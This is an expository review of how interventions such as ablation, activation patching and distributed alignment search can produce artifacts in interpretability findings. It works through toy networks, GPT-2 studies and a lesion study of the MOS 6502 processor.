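# Intervention artifacts: how probing a neural or artificial system can create the causal structure it reports

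## What an intervention tests, and what counts as an artifact

In an intervention, researchers set part of a brain or artificial neural network to a chosen value and let everything downstream respond. They do this because recordings alone don't show whether the activity of a neuron causes a behavior. A neuron that fires whenever an animal turns left may drive the turn, or it may only receive a copy of the signal that does. If an experimenter silences the neuron and the animal turns left exactly as before, it is much less likely that the neuron drives the turn.

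An intervention can put the system into a condition it never enters on its own. An intervention artifact is a reported effect, or part of one, that comes from the procedure rather than from the system's unperturbed operation. Unperturbed operation is what the system does on its ordinary inputs when nobody sets anything inside it.

Neuroscientists intervene by destroying tissue (lesions), quieting or exciting a region for a while with drugs, using light to switch neurons on or off once they carry a light-sensitive protein (optogenetics), or driving current through an electrode to excite the cells and fibres near its tip (electrical stimulation). Interventions on an artificial network are far more exact, because a researcher can read every number inside it, overwrite any of them, and run the same input again. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes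 mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. The field depends heavily on these experiments. With exact control, researchers don't have to worry, as physiologists do, that a drug spread or a current reached the wrong cells. But they can still put the network in unnatural conditions, and exact control may make this more likely, since a program will accept any value.

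### Setting a variable

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. Every variable with arrows pointing into it has a structural equation, which computes its value from its direct causes plus a term for whatever the model leaves out. Setting a variable X to the value x means replacing X's equation with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This removes all the arrows into X from the graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the operation as do(X = x).

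Because of that cut, setting a variable differs from observing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand cuts the arrow from pressure to needle and doesn't change the chance of a storm.

Even perfect observations can leave the causal structure undecided. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cU + V. The rewritten system fits exactly the same observations, but setting Y changes Z only in the original.

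James Woodward, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, sets stricter conditions for an intervention than Pearl does. To test whether X causes Y, the intervention must fix X by itself, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X, and it must not come from something that affects Y by another route. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y. A drug trial without a placebo group breaks the rule against other routes, because taking a pill can help patients whatever the pill contains.

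The causal effect of X on Y is then the value of Y when X is set to one value minus the value of Y when X is set to another, in stated background circumstances. The definition must include the background because, outside simple additive systems, the effect of X depends on the values of the other causes. X counts as a cause of Y if some intervention of this kind changes Y in the background of interest.

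Woodward also distinguishes total causes from direct causes. Let Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, with a = −bc. The two routes from X to Y cancel, so changing X does not change Y, and X is not a total cause of Y. But if a further intervention holds Z fixed, changing X changes Y, so X is a direct cause.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The difference between two logits is the log odds of one token over the other, so researchers often use this logit difference to measure how much more likely a network makes one answer than another.

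At each token position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its position. Each layer in turn reads the stream and adds its output. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream at the last position into logits. Because components add to the stream rather than replace it, information can travel around any of them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that every head therefore has a bypass, which still carries the original input's information after an intervention changes the head.

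Much of the evidence about these methods comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one model, GPT-2 small. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

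Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. In their account, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, which is partly why critics of the methods still use the model even though it is now tiny by comparison with newer ones.

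### Removing, copying and searching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, noise or its value on another input. If the behaviour breaks, the component seems to have mattered, but that alone doesn't show what it contributed. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a component's output may reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place, or that the place is the Colosseum. Zeroing the output removes all of this information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend copying values between prompts instead, because the experimenter can then choose which of these facts to vary.

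Activation patching uses two runs of a network on different inputs. In the source run, the researcher gives the network "The Louvre is in" and stores its internal values. In the base run, the researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in" but replaces an internal value with the one stored from the same place in the source run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied value carries information about which landmark the sentence names. If the source were instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, patching would locate the values that track the language. A patch thus tests a difference between particular inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that its results do not extend beyond the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

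The direction of copying matters too. Suppose a clean prompt brings out the behaviour and a corrupted prompt does not. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run to find which of them suffice to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to find which clean values the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a gate C that is on only when A and B are both on. Denoising A alone does nothing, since B is still off, while noising A alone switches C off. With an OR gate, denoising A alone switches C on, while noising A alone does nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the quantities the two procedures estimate differ by an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network.

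A patch's effect can be compared with the total effect, which is the change in the output when the whole input changes from base to source. Whole-state patching copies the entire internal state at a site from the source run into the base run, with nothing learned or selected. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a whole-state patch gives exactly the total effect if every route from input to output passes through that site. This condition holds, for example, when the site covers all positions of one layer and the two inputs line up token by token.

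Information in a network need not sit in one neuron or one head. It may lie along a direction, a weighted combination of many numbers. Write h_b and h_s for the base and source states and d for a direction of length one. Patching along d replaces h_b with

h_b + d (d · (h_s − h_b)),

so the amount of d in the state comes from the source run and everything at right angles to d stays as it was. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such a direction, or a subspace of several, by training. The researcher first writes the hypothesis down as a small causal model, for instance one with a variable for which name occurs twice. That model predicts what the output should become if this variable took its value from another input. Training then adjusts the direction, with the network's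 own weights frozen, to make the patched output follow the prediction.

Researchers in this tradition call the copying step an interchange intervention. They score it by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both. But IIA does not measure how far each patch moved the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that it can therefore hide an effect larger than that of the whole state. More basically, every network output that IIA scores comes from an altered network.

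### A network of three variables

A very small case shows how much can hang on that. Let an input x be 0 or 1, and let

A = x, B = 1 − x, Y = max(0, A + B − 1).

Units like Y, which add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative, are common in neural networks. When x = 0, A is 0 and B is 1, so the sum A + B − 1 is 0 and Y is 0. When x = 1, A is 1 and B is 0, so Y is again 0. Y is 0 on every ordinary input, so the total effect of x on Y is 0.

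Copying A = 1 from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run leaves B at 1, so Y = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. On the usual reading of a patch, A is sufficient to produce the output. Copying A = 0 into the x = 1 run leaves both variables at 0, so Y = max(0, −1) = 0, which is no change. Copying A and B together into either run recreates the other run, where Y is also 0. The effect of this whole-state patch must equal the total effect, which is zero.

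Ordinary inputs can produce A = 1 or B = 1, but never both together. The patched run combines them, so it is a divergent state, meaning one outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Inspecting A and B separately would not reveal the divergence.

Redundancy also produces the pattern seen for A, a large effect when copied one way and none when copied the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) covers the case where several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision. Patching any one of them flips it, while removing any one may change nothing. We can run the same experiments on a redundant network with A = x, B = x and Y = max(A, B).

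| Experiment | Y = max(0, A + B − 1), with B = 1 − x | Y = max(A, B), with B = x |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input from x = 0 to x = 1 | Y stays 0 | Y goes from 0 to 1 |
| Copy A = 1 into the x = 0 run | Y goes from 0 to 1 | Y goes from 0 to 1 |
| Copy A = 0 into the x = 1 run | Y stays 0 | Y stays 1 |
| Copy A and B from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run | Y stays 0 | Y goes from 0 to 1 |

We can't distinguish these networks by patching A alone if we measure only the size of the change in Y. In the redundant network, A is one of two working routes from x to Y, while in the other network Y never changes. Only the total effect and the joint patch show the difference.

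### Capacity and operation

Patching A tests its capacity, which is what it could do under some setting of the other parts. The patch shows that A can switch Y on whenever B is 1. A's operation is what it does on ordinary inputs when nothing is perturbed. Treating the patch as evidence about operation can lead to the wrong conclusion that Y responds to x through A.

The patch was a good intervention by Woodward's conditions. It fixes A regardless of x, it affects Y only through A, it does not come from anything else that affects Y, and it leaves B unchanged. The background is also ordinary, since x = 0 produces B = 1. On Woodward's account A is a cause of Y, so the experiment's result is correct.

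The result is therefore an artifact only relative to a claim about how the network normally operates. The patch correctly shows that setting A to 1 while B is 1 turns Y on. The same result, from the same procedure, is an artifact when it is offered as evidence for the false claim that the network uses A to pass information about x to Y.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They show that several common methods push networks outside their natural range of states, but they do not call this harmful in general, because the harm is "inherently claim dependent". If researchers loosen a claim to permit some departure from the natural range, that departure stops being harmful. Researchers sometimes want to leave the range, for example to check that a direction that seems to have no effect really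 has none.

People often care about capacity. An engineer who wants to steer a model needs something they can manipulate to change its output, and it hardly matters whether the network ever uses it. Capacity and normal use differ for some parts of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues describe backup name mover heads that do not normally move the name to the output but take over when an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers. Predicting what the model will do after damage requires accounting for these heads, even though a description of how the intact model completes the sentence about Mary and John could omit them.

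When x rises from 0 to 1, the sum A + B − 1 gains 1 through A and loses 1 through B, the kind of cancellation that separates Woodward's total causes from his direct causes. Had B stayed at 1, Y would have switched on. One could therefore argue that the patch reveals a real influence that the total effect does not show. A full explanation of why Y stays at 0 should mention that B falls as A rises. But no ordinary input raises A without lowering B, so no information about x reaches Y in normal operation.

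That answer also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. Suppose the network sometimes received a third input that set both A and B to 1. Y = 1 would then be part of its unperturbed operation, and the patch would reproduce a state that the network reaches without intervention. We can list every input to a toy network but not to a language model, so researchers have to specify which inputs a claim about the model's normal operation covers. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates, and a pathway that is inactive on all of those sentences may still be active on an untested prompt.

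## How the replacement value changes what removing a part shows

A researcher who removes a component from a network has to replace its output with some other value, because later components still use that output in their calculations. An ablation therefore removes the information that the component carried about the input and also makes the rest of the network respond to a new value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing may make the network behave as if it had received a different input. If the new value is inconsistent with the information in other components, it may also put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

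Researchers who ablate a component to find out how important it is usually want to measure the effect of deletion. If they also count damage from spoofing towards the component's importance, that damage is an intervention artifact.

### One unit, five replacement values

Let an input have two features, x (0 or 1) and z (−1 or +1), with all four combinations equally common. Let

A = 10 + z, B = 4x, Y = max(0, A + B − 10).

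A supplies a constant 10 plus a small signal about z. Y's formula subtracts 10 to cancel that constant, so Y depends on the constant being present. All the information about x reaches Y through B. The table gives Y for each input under different replacements for A, and the average squared difference between the altered and intact Y.

| What stands in for A | x=0, z=−1 | x=0, z=+1 | x=1, z=−1 | x=1, z=+1 | Average squared error |
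|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.75 |
| The mean of A, 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A from a randomly drawn input | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | 1.25 |
| A plus Gaussian noise, standard deviation 3 | varies | varies | varies | varies | about 5.6 |
| The best constant, 10.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.69 |

With A at zero, Y no longer responds to x. Someone who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that A carries the signal about x.

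No replacement that ignores the current input can get the error below 0.69, so losing the information about z accounts for 0.69 of the zero ablation's error. The other 8.06 comes from using zero as the replacement value. Adding noise leaves some information about z in place, yet it does about eight times as much damage as the best constant, which removes all of that information.

### Zero, the mean and borrowed values

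Zero ablation shows what a network would do if a component's output were zero. Zero has no special meaning to the downstream layers unless training gives it one, as dropout does by setting random parts of the network to zero during training. Li and Janson expect zero ablation to measure deletion accurately in a network trained with dropout. But they also expect dropout to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to locate.

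Researchers still use zero ablation when nothing better is available. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. The library offers zero ablation for cases without a matched pair of answers, but the paper warns that zeros take the network out of its normal range "by construction".

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the inputs used to compute the average and removes whatever varies, so the choice of inputs affects what the ablation tests. On the IOI task, averaging over sentences of the same type preserves the information that the next word should be a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation to researchers who want their circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean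 ablation to those who take that behavior as given.

A mean can also be a value that the component never produces. A is always 9 or 11. If another unit were active only when A was between 9.5 and 10.5, it would be inactive on every ordinary input but active under mean ablation.

Resample ablation avoids this by copying the component's value from another input chosen at random. It tests how much the output depends on the component's value matching the current input. The copied value is normal on its own, but it carries specific information about the wrong input. In the table, resampling does more damage than mean ablation because it supplies the wrong z half the time, while the mean lies between the two possible values.

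Researchers can reduce such conflicts with counterfactual ablation, which copies the value from a matched prompt, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example. This method removes only part of the component's information, and researchers have to devise matched prompts for each task. Li and Janson point out that some behaviours may have no suitable prompts.

They also doubt that a replacement value can ever be fully normal. The values of the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination that never occurs. They care about whether later computation responds to the difference. If it doesn't, the unnatural combination adds nothing to the measured damage.

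### Noise against a swapped name

Interpretability researchers have used noise mainly to damage the prompt. In a method Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, the researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings (the initial lists of numbers) of the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then uses denoising to find which components restore the answer "Paris".

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject's name with swapping in a similar name, such as "The Colosseum". Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They tested factual recall on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject's name. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with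 Meng's hypothesis that MLP layers around there recall facts. With swapped names, the peak was hardly visible. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped names.

On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 sentences, either by swapping the name or by adding noise, and restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, they detected one of the three name mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads with swapped names. With noise, they detected no name mover heads and two S-inhibition heads, but they also detected a duplicate token head that they had not detected with swapped names.

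Noise also made head 10 in layer 0 appear to hurt performance, although this head normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. The noise goes directly into this early head, and the head's usual attention to the first mention of the name largely disappeared.

The noise also changed attention in later heads, the name movers. Their average attention to the correct name was 0.58 on clean sentences. After noise, it was split almost evenly between the names, with 0.26 on the correct one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. So the noise must have disrupted something beyond the signal these heads carry.

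Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In another model, GPT-J, the name-swap method, applied to numbers, gave a sharper peak than noise did for some arithmetic tasks. They recommend swapping where possible and using noise where no suitable replacement exists.

### The best constant

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, sets the component to the constant that does the least damage:

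a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(X), M(X)).

M(X) is the intact network's output on input X, M_a(X) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between them. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the current input can do less expected damage than the best constant, a*. Such a replacement is drawn from some distribution, so its expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. If another such method does more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing, because a* already removes all the information about the input.

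In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, this excess was most of what the older methods measured. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice of replacement value also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson considered counterfactual ablation the best earlier method where matched prompts exist. Its ranking correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.825 with that from mean ablation and 0.590 with that from zero ablation.

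They also repeated Meng's factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made the effect look less concentrated in particular layers, although it had the opposite effect in Zhang and Nanda's experiment on MLP layers. This means we can't correct older results by assuming that noise always exaggerates how concentrated an effect is.

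Optimal ablation can produce a false negative when the question concerns more than input-specific information. In the toy network, it gives A a score of only 0.69 because the trained constant supplies the 10 that A normally provides, which hides the fact that Y would be useless without it. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every possible replacement value might give the network some information.

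### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour remains. For IOI, Wang and colleagues measured this faithfulness as the ablated model's logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's. Their circuit scored 87%. A score above 100% means that the logit difference is larger in the ablated model than in the full model, and a negative score means that the ablated model gives the wrong name the higher logit.

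Wang and colleagues had scored their circuit by replacing the outputs of heads with means, at the token positions the circuit specified. Miller and colleagues rescored it with other reasonable procedures, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, although the difference was not statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the connections between components, instead of whole heads. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating heads. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, and computing the means over more sentences raised it.

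The most worrying result, a median score well above 100%, came from ablating edges at the specified positions. This procedure most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 0.1 above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

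A network with a known program shows why these disagreements have no single correct resolution. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One such transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses the connection between its input and one attention head only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling copies the same positions back and changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes the positions and breaks the program, just as zeroing A broke Y.

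An earlier study by Arthur Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and then tested three search algorithms that rely on resampling. None fully recovered the expected circuit. When Miller and colleagues had all three ablate edges and scored them against the circuit needed under resampling, all three scored perfectly. Zero ablation correctly shows that the program needs the connection to run, while resampling correctly shows that the connection carries nothing that distinguishes one input from another.

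Li and Janson use faithfulness scores to argue for optimal ablation. They had an algorithm search for circuits of the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit. The best one it found was 29% closer to the full model's output than the hand-built circuit when both used optimal ablation. With each of the other replacement values, even smaller circuits did 84–85% better than the hand-built one. They infer that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. But this inference holds only if the circuit was roughly right, and Wang and colleagues relied on ablation and patching to build it. The trained constants may also supply whatever all IOI answers have in common, so a low error doesn't show that the remaining edges account for all of the circuit's performance.

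### Circuits that change with the procedure

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from GPT-2 models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard asked more broadly how much a discovered circuit changes when the researcher changes the procedure. They included a newer but still small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their search algorithms estimate how much each edge matters, average the estimates over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

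They compared circuits by overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the three runs that differed only in the replacement value, the table gives each circuit's overlap with the median circuit from seven variants of the procedure. In the greater-than task, the model must continue a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned.

| Replacement value | Greater-than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
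|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over inputs | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Mean for each token position | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Value from a corrupted input | 0.57 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

An overlap of 1.00 means that a run produced the median circuit, which may not be the correct one. The greater-than results deserve the most weight because those three circuits differed from the full model's output least often, on 19%, 41% and 20% of inputs respectively. The IOI circuits, which had only six or seven edges, differed on 69–82% of inputs and the agreement circuits on 73–75%, so changes among these circuits reveal little about how the model does either task.

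One comparison suggests that Miller's finding carries over to the newer model. Two of the seven variants selected the same six IOI edges, but the error was 82% with position means and 69% with values from corrupted inputs. They otherwise differed only in how they averaged the scores before choosing edges, so the replacement value presumably caused the gap.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise on the token embeddings from 0.01 to 5 and found that the selected edges changed with it. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2.

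Some of the variation comes from the choice of prompts rather than the replacement value. When Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, the circuits they found had an average overlap of only 0.56. When they computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, without the approximations that search algorithms use, an edge's effect still varied between prompts by about half its average size. This variation needn't be an artifact, since a component may really matter more for some sentences than for others. Even so, a difference between two circuits found with different replacement values could partly reflect the choice of prompts.

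### Removing transistors from a known chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the logic of brain lesion studies to a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, down to its roughly 3,500 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

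Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 others it stopped only one. For 1,565 transistors, it made no difference. By the usual reasoning of lesion studies, the 186 that stopped only one game when disabled include "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors".

The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts that any program can use, such as circuits that add binary digits, so none is specific to one game. A transistor can seem specific to Donkey Kong because, of the three games tested, only that one needs a certain operation before its first frame. A fourth game might need the same operation. The lesion result is true of those three games during start-up, but it doesn't describe what the transistor does.

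The value an experimenter forces on a part can also change what the part appears to specialize in. Jonas and Kording "removed" a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. If a transistor had to be on while Donkey Kong and Space Invaders started and off while Pitfall started, forcing it on would stop only Pitfall and make it look like a Pitfall transistor. Forcing it off would stop only the other two games.

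A defender of lesion studies can argue that brain areas may be more specialised than a processor's transistors, so a lesion that affects one behaviour could reveal more about what the damaged tissue does. Jonas and Kording concede part of this, noting that destroying single neurons in the worm *C. elegans* or the fly can have marked effects on behaviour, and that removing a large unit, such as the console's entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But they regard locating a function as only an early step towards understanding it, and they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains.

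Careful neuropsychologists don't rely on a single lesion but look for double dissociations, in which damage to one area impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to another area does the reverse. This rules out the possibility that one task is just more fragile. The chip would pass this test too, since some transistors stop only one game and others stop only another. A double dissociation shows that the two tasks depend on different parts, but not what either part computes.

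Choosing better tasks is the more promising reply. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then have pointed to the parts that perform it. They add that behaviours that need only one aspect of the brain are extremely difficult, and perhaps technically impossible, to find.

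## Internal states that the network never produces on its own

In the network of three variables, copying A = 1 into the other run created a combination that no input could produce. Grant and colleagues show that patching part of a state often does this, and they work out when it undermines a researcher's conclusion. They also cite patching experiments that depart much further from natural values than copying does, in which researchers multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

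### Mixing coordinates

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, x and y, and ordinary inputs produce exactly the points of a disc of radius 1, so that x² + y² ≤ 1. A patch takes x from the source state and y from the base state. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), the patched state is (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. No patch can go further, because x² and y² are each at most 1 in the original states, so their sum is at most 2.

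Grant and colleagues prove more generally that if no patch between two natural states leaves the natural set, that set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Patching can build any such combination one coordinate at a time, because each of its values occurs in some natural state. The process starts from a natural state with the right first coordinate, patches in the second from a natural state with the right second coordinate, and continues until every coordinate is right. If none of these patches leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to it.

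The only convex sets (those that contain every line segment between two of their points) that pass this test are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. A disc, an ellipse and a tilted rectangle all fail. The theorem also applies to DAS, but the box must line up with the coordinates that DAS has learned.

Li and Janson pointed out that the values in a layer constrain one another closely, so the theorem guarantees that some patches produce states outside the natural set. It does not establish how many patches do so, how far outside the set those states fall, or whether later layers respond to them. Whole-state patching avoids the problem at the patched site because it copies the complete state from a real run, but that state may still conflict with other parts of the network.

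### Measuring the shift in language models

To test whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between natural and altered states. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural states also differ somewhat, so they subtracted a baseline distance between natural samples.

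They tested three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a model's average states in two conditions. They repeated an experiment on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the state from them. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same Llama model with natural states.
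- Boundless DAS is a variant of DAS that also learns how large the patched subspace should be. They compared 1,000 patched states with natural ones.

All three methods moved states further from the natural distribution than the baseline. This included mean-difference patching, which adds only one fixed vector and changes the model's behaviour as intended with high accuracy.

Patched states can diverge from natural ones even when accuracy is high. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort artificial data into ten classes, then used DAS to find the features it relied on. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.997, although its patched states had spread beyond the natural clusters. One way they reduced this spread was to add the counterfactual latent loss, a training penalty for straying from natural states. Across 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence were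 less accurate on a group of held-out classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But only some of those runs used the penalty, which may explain part of the relationship.

### A silent unit that changes the answer

A four-input network from Grant and colleagues shows how a patch can give the expected answer by an unnatural route. Its inputs are h₁ to h₄, and its three hidden units are

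u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Class A has two natural states, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2.

The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Their difference is m = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds m to each class-B state to turn it into a class-A state.

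| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 + m | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 + m | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch succeeds both times if we look only at the class. B2 + m gets there through u₁, which the network also uses to recognise A1. B1 + m gets there only through u₃, which is zero for all four natural states. The patch lowers h₄ to −0.5, a value it never takes naturally, and u₃ subtracts h₄, so the negative value switches the unit on. Grant and colleagues call a route like this a hidden pathway. (This report calls it a dormant pathway.)

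Both patched states are divergent, since no natural state contains a 0.5, but only B1 + m relies on the dormant pathway. So we can't conclude that a patch used the wrong mechanism just because it produced a divergent state.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking the result by moving the patched state to the nearest blend of natural class-A states. For B1 + m, that is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero, so the change of class disappears. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the change. However, the nearest blend for B2 + m is the same point, so the check also removes a change that didn't involve u₃. The point is the midpoint between A1 and A2, the only blend of them that doesn't count as class A. Another check they recommend, comparing which units are active, separates the two cases. B2 + m has u₁ on and the other two units off, as A1 does, whereas B1 + m has u₃ on, unlike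 any natural state.

### The same patch in another context

A divergent state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context. The three classes now have separate scores:

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1.

The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. In every natural state u₃ is zero, so C can't win unless c is above 1.25.

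For B1 + m, where u₃ is 0.5, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. If c is 0.5, C scores 0 and the answer is A, as the researcher intended. If c is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the answer is C. Without the patch, B1 gives B in both contexts. B2 + m gives A in both, because it leaves u₃ at zero.

Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. A researcher who tested the patch only at c = 0.5 would see the expected result and miss the other effect. Testing every context is impossible in a real model, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and trying it in several contexts.

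### When divergence does no harm

Some unnatural changes have no effect on later computation. Suppose the next layer computes x − y and 2x − 2y. Adding 1 to both x and y leaves both results unchanged, however unusual the new values are. Such a change lies in the layer's null space, the set of changes that its weights map to zero. Changing a negative sum inside a unit like u₁ also has no effect if the sum stays negative.

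Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the behavioural null space, the set of changes that leave a chosen function's output the same for the natural states considered. Which changes belong to this set depends on the contexts included. A dormant behavioural change lies in the null space for a small set of contexts but outside it for a larger one.

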